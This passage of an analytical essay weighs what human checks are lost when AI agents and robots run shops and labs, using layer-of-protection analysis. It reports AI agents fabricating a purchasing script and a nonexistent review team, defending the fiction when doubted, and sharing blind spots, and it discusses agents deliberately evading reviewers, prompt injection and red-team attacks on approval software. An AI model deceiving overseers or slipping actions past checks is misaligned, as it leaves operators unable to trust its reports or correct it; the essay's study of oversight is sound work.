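The newest published success rate for robots in a real workplace is far higher, though it comes from easier work. AgiBot (2026) reported that in June its humanoids performed 64,828 tasks on a factory line that inspects tablet computers and succeeded in 99.99% of them, which leaves about six failures. Factory robots repeat a few movements in a fixed place, and engineers had prepared this line for months. Yicai Global's *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that the engineers resolved about 60 problems, including lost commands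 and sensor misreadings that led to collisions. A count of finished tasks from the Shanghai shop can't be compared with either percentage because it leaves out failed attempts.

Shops are harder for robots partly because of small details. 东方财富网 reports that one convenience chain had earlier tried robots on the night shift and gave up when they kept dropping glass bottles wet with condensation.

Most humanoids don't yet do this kind of work. Companies shipped more than 22,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to figures Gasgoo cites from the research firm Counterpoint. Over 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 machines together. Ren declined to say when shops could run robots unattended on a large scale, saying it depended on the task.

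In June 2026 Hong Kong was preparing to open a 24-hour shop on the Hung Hom waterfront staffed only by a humanoid robot, Xiao Gai. The financial secretary, Paul Chan, announced the project, according to eWeek's *A Humanoid Robot Is About to Run a 24-Hour Store* (2026). The robot would stock the shelves, fetch the goods and handle the checkout (Landymore, *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees*, 2026). Its maker, the Beijing firm Galbot, planned another 100 such shops in ten cities.

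These were plans, and most of the details came from Galbot. The company already had a similar shop in Shanghai. Wenhui Daily's *Robot-run store debuts in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the shop stocks more than 300 items and can handle around 500 orders a day. A robot that both stocks and sells replaces two people. If an agent such as Luna also chose the stock, the only person to handle an order before the customer might be the delivery driver, who sees a closed box.

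### When a person steers the robot from elsewhere

Wenhui Daily reports that the Shanghai shop supports unattended operation and "remote dispatch". That might mean that a person sends the robot its tasks, or only that a central computer does. The difference matters because a person steering the robot from another building can watch through its cameras and refuse to continue, much as a barista can.

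Remote operators are probably a weaker check than baristas, though. In 2025, workers in Manila monitored robots that stocked drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Each worker was responsible for about 50 robots and took over only when one had trouble, such as when it dropped a can. If every robot did 12 tasks an hour, the average for the robots in Shanghai, the operator would have six seconds for each task. An operator in another country also has little idea of what a particular shop normally sells.

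The larger problem is that the robot calls an operator when it has trouble handling an item, such as when it drops a can. It can shelve 1,000 toilet seat covers without dropping any, so operators will miss the agent's mistake in placing that order unless the company also asks them to look at unusual orders.

Companies also have a strong reason to use fewer operators over time. 新智元 asks what commercial value robots would have if 100 shops needed 100 teams of engineers to look after them. A software update might therefore remove a shop's remote operator, and whatever checking the operator did, without anyone presenting it as a safety change.

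### What goes when a robot stocks the shelf

A person who stocks a shelf sees the goods, can refuse to handle them, and gets tired. People in agent-run shops rarely acted on what they saw or refused to handle goods, but they could have.

A robot may count the goods better than a person would, but it has no reason to find the count odd. The robot in Shanghai that put the chewing gum back was comparing the shelf with where the goods belonged. If an agent had decided that the shop should display 999 toilet seat covers, the robot would have used the same skill to keep them in order. An operator could tell the robot to report any item whose stock exceeds a month's sales, which might work better than hoping that a clerk speaks up. But somebody has to think of the rule and connect the report to a person or program that can stop the next order.

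Human workers' ability to refuse instructions is harder to replace. The baristas in Stockholm knew that eggs explode in a high-speed oven, and they answered to Andon Labs as well as to Mona. A robot that runs on a language model can also decline an instruction, but this protects against an agent's mistake only if the robot doesn't make the same one. Two agents can share a mistake, as when the same false document convinced both Claudius and Seymour Cash, and a shop may well use one model both to place its orders and to direct its robots.

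Robots can also pass habits to one another. According to 新智元, AgiBot's software records what went well and badly during the day, draws general lessons from it at night, and makes them available to other robots. If one robot discovers that its wrist camera helps it find a hidden hook, the next robot can avoid several failed attempts. A wrong lesson could presumably spread in the same way, whereas clerks who each learned the job separately would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

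Human fatigue limits how much damage a bad instruction can do in a day, but the robots in Shanghai barely slowed down. They completed 337 tasks in the first four and a half hours, or 75 an hour, according to 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2便利店在岗4.5小时 累计完成337项任务* (2026). They averaged 71 an hour over the remaining nineteen and a half hours, even though that period included the night. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks changed and customers set part of the pace.

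When a human team goes home at ten, everyone has until morning to notice a mistake. At their average pace, the six robots could do about 640 tasks during the nearly nine hours they spent without a manager. A robot may work more slowly than a person and still do more in a day. TechSpot cites a January 2026 report that put humanoids at about half the speed of people. At that speed, a robot working for 24 hours does as much as a person does in 12, which is longer than most shops ask anyone to stock shelves.

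### What robot safety systems check instead

Engineers take great care in designing robots' safety systems, which are meant to keep the machines from hurting people. In its G2 manual, AgiBot warns users not to touch the inside of the elbow joints, put their feet near the wheels, or stand between the robot and a wall.

International standards for industrial robots give two main ways to let people work beside a moving machine. One limits the force and pressure of any contact, with lower limits for the face than for the thigh, for example. The other keeps a minimum distance, and slows or stops the robot when someone comes too close. In simplified form:

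minimum distance = distance the person covers before the robot stops + distance the robot covers in that time + a margin for sensor error

The standards assume that a person walks at up to 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes half a second to react and stop, the person can cover 0.8 metres in that time. The separation distance must also include the robot's own movement and the margin.

A sensor can measure everything in this calculation in a few thousandths of a second, and a laboratory can test it by pressing the robot's arm against a gauge. Whether the shop needs more napkins depends on sales, storage space and what is already on order. A force sensor measures none of these, and the arm pushes just as hard on the last packet as on the first. The robot's maker doesn't know the shop, so it could hardly certify the robot for good judgment about the shop's stock.

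Barriers are a partial exception. A fence around an industrial robot is designed to prevent collisions, but it also limits the robot to whatever people bring inside. A fence would have kept the cleaning robot in Shanghai from wandering into the street. According to TechSpot, South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids share factory workspaces with people under an exemption from the rules on safety barriers, with additional safeguards. Those safeguards would need to restrict where the robots can go as well as protect people from collisions.

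### Agents that use a robot as a tool

The same agent can make purchases and control the robot. In 2026, researchers built agents that call a robot's abilities, such as moving to a shelf or picking up a can, the same way Claudius called its email tool.

Checking that a robot's action worked is harder than checking that an email was sent. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that reaches for a cup but closes its gripper on empty air. The controller records a completed movement and the planning agent receives no error, yet the cup is still on the table. The paper notes that developers usually build a robot's safety mechanisms separately and often rely on low-level ones such as an emergency stop. Its system adds several layers of protection and a verifier that uses evidence from the scene to determine whether the task succeeded, failed or needs a new plan.

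Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, calculate how much such a verifier helps. Suppose that one attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, that the verifier judges the attempt correctly with probability α, and that the robot may try up to k times. The robot tries again whenever the verifier reports a failure, rightly or wrongly, which has the probability:

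r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

The chance that the step really succeeds, and that the verifier accepts it, is then:

p* = pα(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

If each attempt at a step succeeds 85% of the time, a robot without a verifier has a 0.85^10, or about 20%, chance of finishing a ten-step job correctly. With a verifier that is right 90% of the time and up to five attempts per step, the chance rises to 82%. With a verifier that guesses at random, it is 14%, slightly worse than with no verifier.

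The calculation applies equally to sensible and senseless jobs. If the agent plans to carry 120 eggs into a kitchen without a stove, a good verifier confirms that the eggs have arrived. A clumsy robot would have failed to complete that plan four times out of five, but it would have failed at good plans just as often. An operator who has seen few bad plans completed should therefore expect to see more after an upgrade, though this is not a reason to keep a clumsy robot.

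Wang and colleagues also give the agent a lasting record of the objects around it, which the model reads before each decision. This could restore some of what a human stocker sees, because the record would show the full storeroom when the agent considered another order. Their system includes a separate safety component that limits what the agent may do, and an operator could use such a component to enforce rules about quantities. The verifier alone cannot do this, since it only compares the outcome with the instruction.

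### Laboratories that run through the night

Laboratories have gone further than shops in removing manual steps, partly because they can arrange the room around the machines. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which accepts experiments over the internet. The model proposed experiments aimed at making proteins more cheaply without using living cells, the machines ran them, and the model used the measurements to plan the next round.

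The system ran 36,000 experiments over six months, almost 200 a day, with minimal human intervention, according to R&D World. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports that the system lowered the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. The work covered only that one protein, which researchers commonly use for testing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

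People still prepared and handled the chemicals, and improved the procedures that the machines followed. Before the machines ran each of the model's designs, software checked that the equipment could physically carry it out. This check was designed to prevent wasted work and, like a robot's force limit, doesn't assess whether the experiment is a good idea. That mattered little in this project, because people had chosen a harmless goal and fixed it in advance.

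A technician who mixes each sample by hand could not keep doing 200 different experiments a day for long, and would also read the labels. The people who still handle chemicals at Ginkgo might notice an unexpected substance, but only if the design calls for something that isn't already in the machine.

The model can even write the laboratory notebook. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, calls the first time she saw one of its entries "the really wild moment" (Riddle, 2026, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). A notebook normally lets a colleague check what somebody did. If the system that designed the experiment also writes the notes, the colleague needs the machines' own logs to check the work independently.

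The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new materials such as battery ingredients, and works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes what happens when a rack jams or a sample spills there at night. Work halts, and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. As with the drink-stocking robots in Japan, the alert follows a mechanical fault, so no one is alerted when an experiment runs smoothly but produces meaningless results.

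The laboratory has had some trouble of that second kind. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists who read the paper questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. These readers' check was slow, but they knew the subject and were independent of the laboratory.

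Early on, the A-Lab's team also had to rig up a fake finger to start one of the machines, because the robots had no way to press its button. The manufacturer had presumably assumed that a person would be there to press it, and that person could have glanced at the sample first. The fake finger required no change to the machine, so the manufacturer might never learn that a person no longer started it.

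### DNA suppliers as a place to check orders

The centralised supply of synthetic DNA arose for practical reasons but has become a deliberate safety check, and it is an example of checking the order itself. Laboratories buy much of their synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A customer sends the sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Supply became centralised because the equipment was expensive and hard to run, so a large supplier could do the work more cheaply than each laboratory could.

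Central supply of DNA offered little protection by itself. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address by a supplier that had not realised what it was. But central supply meant that a fairly small number of companies saw most orders before making the DNA. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen what they sold. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance the following year.

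Screening software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and the company checks who is buying. If there is a match, a specialist examines it and may ask what the customer wants the sequence for. The company can then refuse the order. The supplier therefore considers the purpose of an order, which a robot's safety system does not do. The supplier also has trained staff, a written procedure and a reason to refuse.

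The screening itself is a designed control, but the chokepoint where it happens arose from a commercial arrangement. Governments and companies recognised that this was a good place to put a check and began to rely on it. Because people know about the check, they can test and repair it. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. They had already worked with the software's suppliers, and updates caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences.

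Benchtop synthesisers weaken the screening of DNA orders because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the sequence need not go to an outside supplier. The machine's maker knows who bought it but may not know what the buyer produces, or who uses the machine after a resale. Existing machines have limits, and most laboratories still find it convenient to order by post. Screening depends on laboratories using central suppliers, and they have less practical reason to do so as the machines improve.

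The machine's maker can replace part of the check by vetting customers before a sale, requiring each user to log in, and having the machine screen every sequence before it starts. The maker may also be the only source of the machine's supplies, in which case the buyer has to keep buying from it. That dependence exists for commercial reasons, but regulators could use it as they used the central suppliers.

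Rules on DNA screening have not kept pace. A 2024 US framework told federal agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy only from DNA suppliers and machine makers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every supplier to screen orders. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules for mail-order DNA and benchtop machines as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve them before they become law.

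## How to measure the protection a manual step gives

The researchers who tested DNA-screening software knew which sequences coded for toxins, so they could count the ones it missed. The owner of a shop run by an AI agent rarely knows how many bad orders the agent places, or how many of those are stopped by the person who clicks "buy". Chemical engineers face the same two unknowns and have a simple way to combine them.

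### Layers of protection

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method from CCPS's 2001 handbook, the analyst estimates how often the cause of a harm occurs, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each layer of protection fails:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Suppose a faulty gauge would overfill a tank once every ten years, and an operator who hears the alarm fails to close the valve one time in ten. The tank then overflows about once a century. The last step, according to AIChE, is to evaluate this risk and see whether the plant needs another layer of protection.

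A layer gets credit for reducing risk only if it is independent, open to audit, specific (able to detect and stop the particular harm in question), and dependable (able to reduce the risk by a known amount). It must usually also fail no more than one time in ten.

People barely meet that last condition. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives one failure in ten as the typical assumption for an operator in a well-designed system. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (Miché and Périnet, 2009), from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS, is slightly stricter and gives no credit to somebody who fails exactly one time in ten. Its method starts from a failure rate of about one in 100 and lowers the rating if the person has trouble getting the information, working out what it means, or acting on it. One serious shortcoming, such as never seeing the price at which the agent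 has resold an item, reduces the rating to zero.

### An invented shop

Suppose a shop's agent prepares 1,000 orders a month, and 2% of them, or 20, are seriously wrong. A purchaser has to click to place each order and catches half of the bad ones. The person who stocks the shelves catches a fifth of the rest. The harm here is that the wrong goods go on sale.

Ten bad orders get past the purchaser, and eight of those get past the stocker. The probability that both steps fail is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, four times the usual limit, so they get no credit. This means only that the owner should not rely on them when deciding whether the shop is safe enough. They still stop 12 bad orders a month.

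| Arrangement | Bad orders that reach the shelf each month |
|---|---|
| Purchaser and stocker both check | 8 |
| Stocker trusts whatever the purchaser approved | 10 |
| Software buys and a robot stocks | 20 |
| The same, with ten times as many orders | 200 |

The last row matters because automation usually changes the volume of orders as well as the checks. A purchaser could hardly read 10,000 orders a month, so the manual step also limited the number of orders. An owner who compared only the catch rates would expect removing both steps to add 12 bad orders a month, but could end up with 192 more.

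The result also depends on which harm is being measured. If the owner cares about money spent on useless goods and the supplier doesn't take returns, the stocker acts too late to prevent the harm, so ten bad orders get through instead of eight.

A catch rate has to include the days when the step doesn't work normally. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of a relief valve, which lets gas out of a vessel before the pressure bursts it. In several companies' studies, the relief valve itself failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But 1% to 4% of the time, workers had left a second valve on the same pipe closed, which makes the relief valve useless, despite a tag meant to keep it open. For a purchase step, the equivalent might be a colleague who covers for the purchaser one day in five and approves everything unread. If the purchaser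 catches 50% of bad orders, the step as a whole then catches only 40%, so 12 of every 20 bad orders get past it instead of ten.

Engineers developed LOPA for rare events, and its simple multiplication can mislead when a layer has to act often. Bridges and colleagues describe a device that has to act ten times a year but that staff test only once. If it has a 1% chance of being broken at any given moment, multiplying that by ten gives one accident every ten years. The correct figure is about one in 50 years, because an accident can't happen more often than the device breaks. Multiplying is reasonable for a purchaser whose attention can lapse on one order and return for the next. But a purchaser whose manager has told them to stop asking questions is more like a broken device, because they will miss every bad order until somebody finds out.

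Even a careful calculation gives only a rough answer. Bridges and colleagues estimate that each factor can usually be ten times too high or too low. They note that to get a licence, American nuclear companies had to show that a reactor would suffer a core meltdown no more than once in a million years. By their count, the world's commercial reactors had between five and eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly a thousand times the predicted rate. They recommend trusting comparisons between safety measures more than the absolute numbers. A shop with 1,000 orders a month has an advantage over a reactor because it soon collects real data.

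### Checks that miss the same mistakes

Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the checks fail independently. When two layers share a cause of failure, Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* advises giving credit to only one of them. Bridges and colleagues apply a similar rule to people, letting an analyst count any one work group, such as a shift of operators, only once per scenario. Miché and Périnet accept a check as independent if a different person does it, or if the same person does it as part of a separate task. They don't count people noticing their own mistakes while they work. In a presentation, Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) calls it "problematic" to demonstrate that an operator's tasks are independent, partly because the same person often runs the process and protects it.

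Two reviewers who have never met can still miss the same bad orders, because some mistakes are harder to see than others. Suppose that ten of the shop's 20 bad orders are obvious and ten are subtle, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. About eight bad orders will get past both reviewers, nearly all of them subtle. Multiplying the reviewers' overall failure rates would give an estimate of only five, because each reviewer misses half of the bad orders. A third reviewer with the same strengths would catch less than one more.

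The effect is probably stronger when both checkers are copies of one language model. In Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from giving discounts. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Cash then denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic reports that Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop revenue.

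The ratio of approvals to denials doesn't by itself prove that Cash was a poor check, since some customers may have deserved a refund. The rise in refunds and credits is better evidence, because it suggests that the generosity had moved to another form. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money despite Cash, its chief executive. Anthropic also finds it unsurprising that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, because both ran on the same underlying model.

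The problem was also not that Claudius ignored its boss. Over several months of a deployment with this kind of hierarchy, Andon Labs saw no agent overrule or sidestep its chief executive. An operator who tested only whether the agent waited for approval would have given Cash a perfect score.

### Approval fatigue

A person is more independent of the agent than a second copy of its model, but people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic has measured this approval fatigue in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approved 93% of these requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to a later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

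A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention when most requests are harmless. In the invented shop, a perfect purchaser would approve 98% of orders, and one who caught only half of the bad orders would approve 99%. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

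Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew the company was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no damage. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who did so was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

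The hypothetical purchaser handles about 50 orders each working day. If the purchaser's catch rate also fell to 5%, they would miss 19 of the 20 bad orders, and the stocker would then miss about 15 of those.

Real users might do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing auto mode, software meant to replace most of these requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Its 11% failure rate just misses the LOPA standard for credit, and the testers fall far short of it.

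The counts can also be used to check whether the testers and the software failed independently. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch these as any others. Some commands apparently looked innocent to both, so using both gives less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let certain commands run without a request for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Like the closed valve beside the relief valve, such a rule can keep a dangerous command from reaching the check, even if the check works perfectly.

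Counting refusals can also miss the oversight of people who watch an agent work and interrupt it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when needed. This can work better for software, which a programmer can usually restore, than for a shop's orders, which a supplier may ship before anyone steps in.

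The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it often labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figure is probably below 73%. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and a shop's agent would probably take a larger share of irreversible actions.

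Still, going by this figure, most approval requests are probably unnecessary. If an operator asked a person to approve only the irreversible actions, 1,000 requests would fall to about eight, few enough for someone to read. But it's hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym waitlist found that it couldn't reverse the cancellation only after making it.

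### Planted errors and near misses

A shop can test its purchaser much as Anthropic tested the programmers. The owner adds a fake order to the queue, for example one for 600 cartons of milk instead of 60, and makes sure nothing is ordered if the purchaser clicks. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

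The fake orders need to include several kinds of mistake, because a purchaser who notices a wrong quantity may miss a wrong price. Testing a stocker means putting the wrong goods in a delivery and having someone ready to remove them before a customer buys them.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often a purchaser catches fake orders. If they catch ten of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, they would have to catch 29 in a row. Few shops will have a purchaser who does that, but 20 or 30 tests are enough to distinguish someone who checks orders from someone who approves them without checking.

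Testing with fake orders can also make the purchaser more attentive. Miché and Périnet warn that people who make routine inspections and never find a fault may come to feel that the task is pointless, and they suggest surprise visits and spot checks to keep up attention. Fake orders could also keep up attention by giving the purchaser something to find, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continued.

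The owner should also count the good orders the purchaser rejects. If the purchaser rejects 5% of the 980 good orders, they turn down 49 good orders for every ten bad ones they stop. The agent and the customers will then have reason to complain about most refusals, and the purchaser may become reluctant to refuse any order.

Recording near misses takes less work than testing. Bridges and colleagues count it as a near miss when trouble reaches the last one or two layers, or somebody finds a layer that isn't working. They estimate that companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but the industry reports about two. In a shop, a near miss could be an order that the purchaser refused, a delivery that the stocker sent back, or a week when nobody was reading the orders.

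The owner can't calculate a catch rate from refusals alone, because they leave out the bad orders that nobody noticed. The owner has to look for those separately, as the Boston researchers did when they read patients' charts to find medication errors that nurses had missed. If somebody carefully rereads 200 of the 990 orders that the purchaser approved and finds two bad ones, the 990 probably include about ten. If the purchaser also refused ten bad orders that month, the catch rate is about 50%. Recording when someone first noticed each bad order also helps, because the value of a delay depends on how quickly people discover mistakes.

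### Removing a step on trial

The most direct way to find out what a step does is to remove it where mistakes would do little harm. The shop could let software place a random half of its orders under $20 and keep sending the other half to the purchaser. A small prepaid balance would limit the loss. Random choice matters because otherwise the owner might automate the easiest orders and conclude that the rest didn't need checking either.

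If 2% of purchases are bad without the click and 1% with it, such a trial would need about 2,300 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than four months' worth of the shop's orders, even if all of them cost less than $20. Planted errors give an answer sooner, but a trial can reveal effects that nobody thought to test, such as a stocker becoming more careful after learning that no person approved the order.

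Anthropic made a similar comparison without random assignment. It had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions in which people approved the commands, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, though, so the software may not explain the whole difference. The change in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom is even harder to interpret, because the agent got a newer model and a chief executive at the same time as it gained the freedom to spend up to $80.

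### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation can run thousands of orders without buying anything. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, can help estimate the frequency of bad orders, the first number in the LOPA formula, because the simulated agent uses the same kind of model that would run the shop.

The simulation can't show how often a human stocker would catch a bad delivery, because code does the stocking. A programmer could add a simulated stocker who rejects a fifth of bad deliveries, but the results would only reflect the programmer's guess. A language model could play the stocker instead. Unlike a person, it would not get tired, see the pile of napkins already in the storeroom, or worry about annoying the boss, and it might miss the same mistakes the agent misses.

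Even the frequency of bad orders may differ outside the simulation. Andon Labs reports that customers at its real machines usually tried to trick the agents several times a day. Many worked for AI companies and enjoyed the tricks, which Andon Labs acknowledges makes the tests somewhat less realistic. An ordinary shop would probably have fewer such customers than those offices, but more than a simulation designed without any. Anthropic started Project Vend partly because it thought simulations "only get you so far".

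### If the agent works against the check

The tests so far treat bad orders as accidents. In a control evaluation, researchers assume that the model may be trying to get around its safeguards, and measure whether the safeguards would still prevent harm. They can do this without believing that the model is hostile, because they want to know whether the protection depends on the model's good intentions.

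Anthropic lists four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent might be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions an attacker hid in something it reads, or pursue a goal of its own. In describing the design of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it evaluates every model for pursuing its own goals but did not see this in practice.

A step that catches accidents may fail against an agent with a harmful goal, because the agent can choose actions that the checker is likely to miss, while accidents happen regardless of what the checker would notice. In the example of the two reviewers, about 41% of accidental bad orders got past both. An agent that wanted a bad order to succeed, and knew what people tend to miss, would avoid the obvious kind, and about 81% of its bad orders would get through even though the reviewers were working as well as before.

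Anthropic also designed auto mode to resist persuasion. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A purchaser could similarly look at the product page and the sales records before reading the agent's reasons for the purchase.

Testing against deliberate attacks requires people who look for weak points. Anthropic had the research company Apollo Research attack auto mode for two weeks, and changed the software in response. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to succeed. For the same reason, how well a purchaser catches honest mistakes doesn't show how well they would do against a determined agent. Physical limits depend less on the agent's motives. A stocker can carry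 only so many boxes whatever the agent intends, though an agent with money might hire a second stocker.

### Checking that the step exists

Before measuring a manual step, an operator has to confirm that it happens, and the agent's claim that it does isn't enough evidence. One vending agent made up a script for purchasing from Amazon. When Axel, a staff member at Andon Labs, doubted the script, the agent said it was missing from its list of tools because it ran on a separate server. That explanation would have accounted for any lack of evidence. After Axel raised the possibility of shutting it down, the agent offered to stop preparing carts, but it never admitted that it hadn't been preparing any.

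The agent was right that a human made the final click, so an auditor who asked only about that would have received a true answer. But the auditor might also have believed that software had already entered the right product, quantity and address, and that the human only had to click. The purchaser might have believed this too, and checked less carefully.

Another Andon Labs agent, the one that invented a four-person pricing team, claimed that at least two team members reviewed every price change and that the company regularly documented and audited the process. As described, this process meets several of the conditions for credit. An auditor who asked to see a dated review or speak to the compliance officer would have found that neither existed.

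For purchases, the best evidence comes from records that the agent can't write. The company can compare its Amazon order history, which shows what it bought and when, with the agent's requests to see which ones a person changed or refused. The history may not show who placed each order. The invented script supposedly logged in to the company's own account with a saved password, and if such a script existed and placed an order by itself, the order could look the same as a person's. To tell the two apart, the company would have to give the purchaser a separate login that the agent couldn't use.

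## Whether to keep, replace or drop manual steps

A catch rate measures how many bad orders a manual step stops, but the owner still has to decide whether stopping them is worth the cost. In the invented shop with 1,000 orders a month, the stocker stops two bad orders that the purchaser missed. If each would waste $30 of stock, the stocker's check saves $60 a month, which is too little to justify employing someone just to do it.

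People who urge caution needn't defend every manual step. They can ask only that owners find out what a step does before they remove it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some manual steps prevent harm.
2. The owners of these steps often don't know it.
3. Automation removes the steps to save money or time.
4. Nothing takes over the lost protection unless somebody looks for it.

Uber's self-driving test cars illustrate these premises. Until late 2017, two employees rode in each car. Uber then dropped the one who wasn't at the wheel, saying that this person only noted what happened around the car, which staff could get from the logs afterwards. In March 2018, a car with a single operator killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone. A second employee might have objected to the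 phone, or might have been too busy typing to notice it. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it put two people in each car again.

### Objections to the premises

Some manual steps prevent harm, as when Boston's nurses stopped dozens of wrong prescriptions. But better agents may soon make too few mistakes to need these steps. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff, and Vendo rejected it, Lichtenberg reports. Half a year earlier, the agent in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom had accepted forged documents.

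Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded items as obtained when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. A person checking for fraud would have found little, but a person comparing Vendo's notes with the boxes in the storeroom would have found the false entries. So an upgrade can make one manual step redundant and leave another as useful as before.

It is harder to show that owners often don't know what their manual steps prevent. The maker of the Therac-25 didn't know, but investigators studied that company because patients died. Nobody investigates a warehouse that automated its packing without incident, so the share of removed steps that had protected somebody could be one in five or one in 500.

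Quick checks before removing manual steps can be worthwhile even if few removals lead to losses. If one removed step in 50 leads to a $20,000 loss, and an afternoon of questions would reveal half of these cases in time to prevent the loss, the questions are worth an average of $200 per step. For a shop whose worst likely loss is $500 of napkins, the same calculation gives $5, enough to cover a few minutes' conversation with the stocker.

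Competition gives companies a reason to remove people from a process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand control to AI. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told *Fortune* that established companies should fear rivals that "basically have no humans in them at all".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about competition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that poorly controlled AI is usually bad for business, citing self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records have dropped out. But customers and investors can react only to failures they can see, and a rise in deaths like the one at the Pittsburgh children's hospital may not make the news the way a car crash does.

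Owners also automate steps because people make mistakes in them, as Boston's hospital staff did when they copied prescriptions by hand.

People may also replace a protection without having noticed that a manual step once provided it. The US rule that brokers must block oversized orders does what slow clerks once did, though regulators didn't write it to replace the clerks. Replacements of this kind tend to come after something has gone wrong.

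There is some evidence that few designers are working on replacements in advance. For *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a program to sort 1,223 papers about how people use AI. Of the papers from early 2026, 67.3% favoured making AI as effortless to use as possible, while 13.1% defended human control, down from 19.1% in 2025. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a researcher who wants clearer menus may not object to safety checks.

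Xu and colleagues separate friction that only wastes effort, such as a cluttered screen, from friction that makes people think, such as conflicting conclusions from two AI systems. Most manual steps contain both. Carrying a crate is wasted effort once a robot can do it, but reading its label may not be.

### What manual steps cost workers

An agent that depends on people can treat them as if they were always available. Leah Stamm of Andon Labs was the main human contact for Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop. Luna once booked an internet installation without asking whether she was free. It then asked her to be at the shop at 8 a.m. the next day, a Sunday, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*

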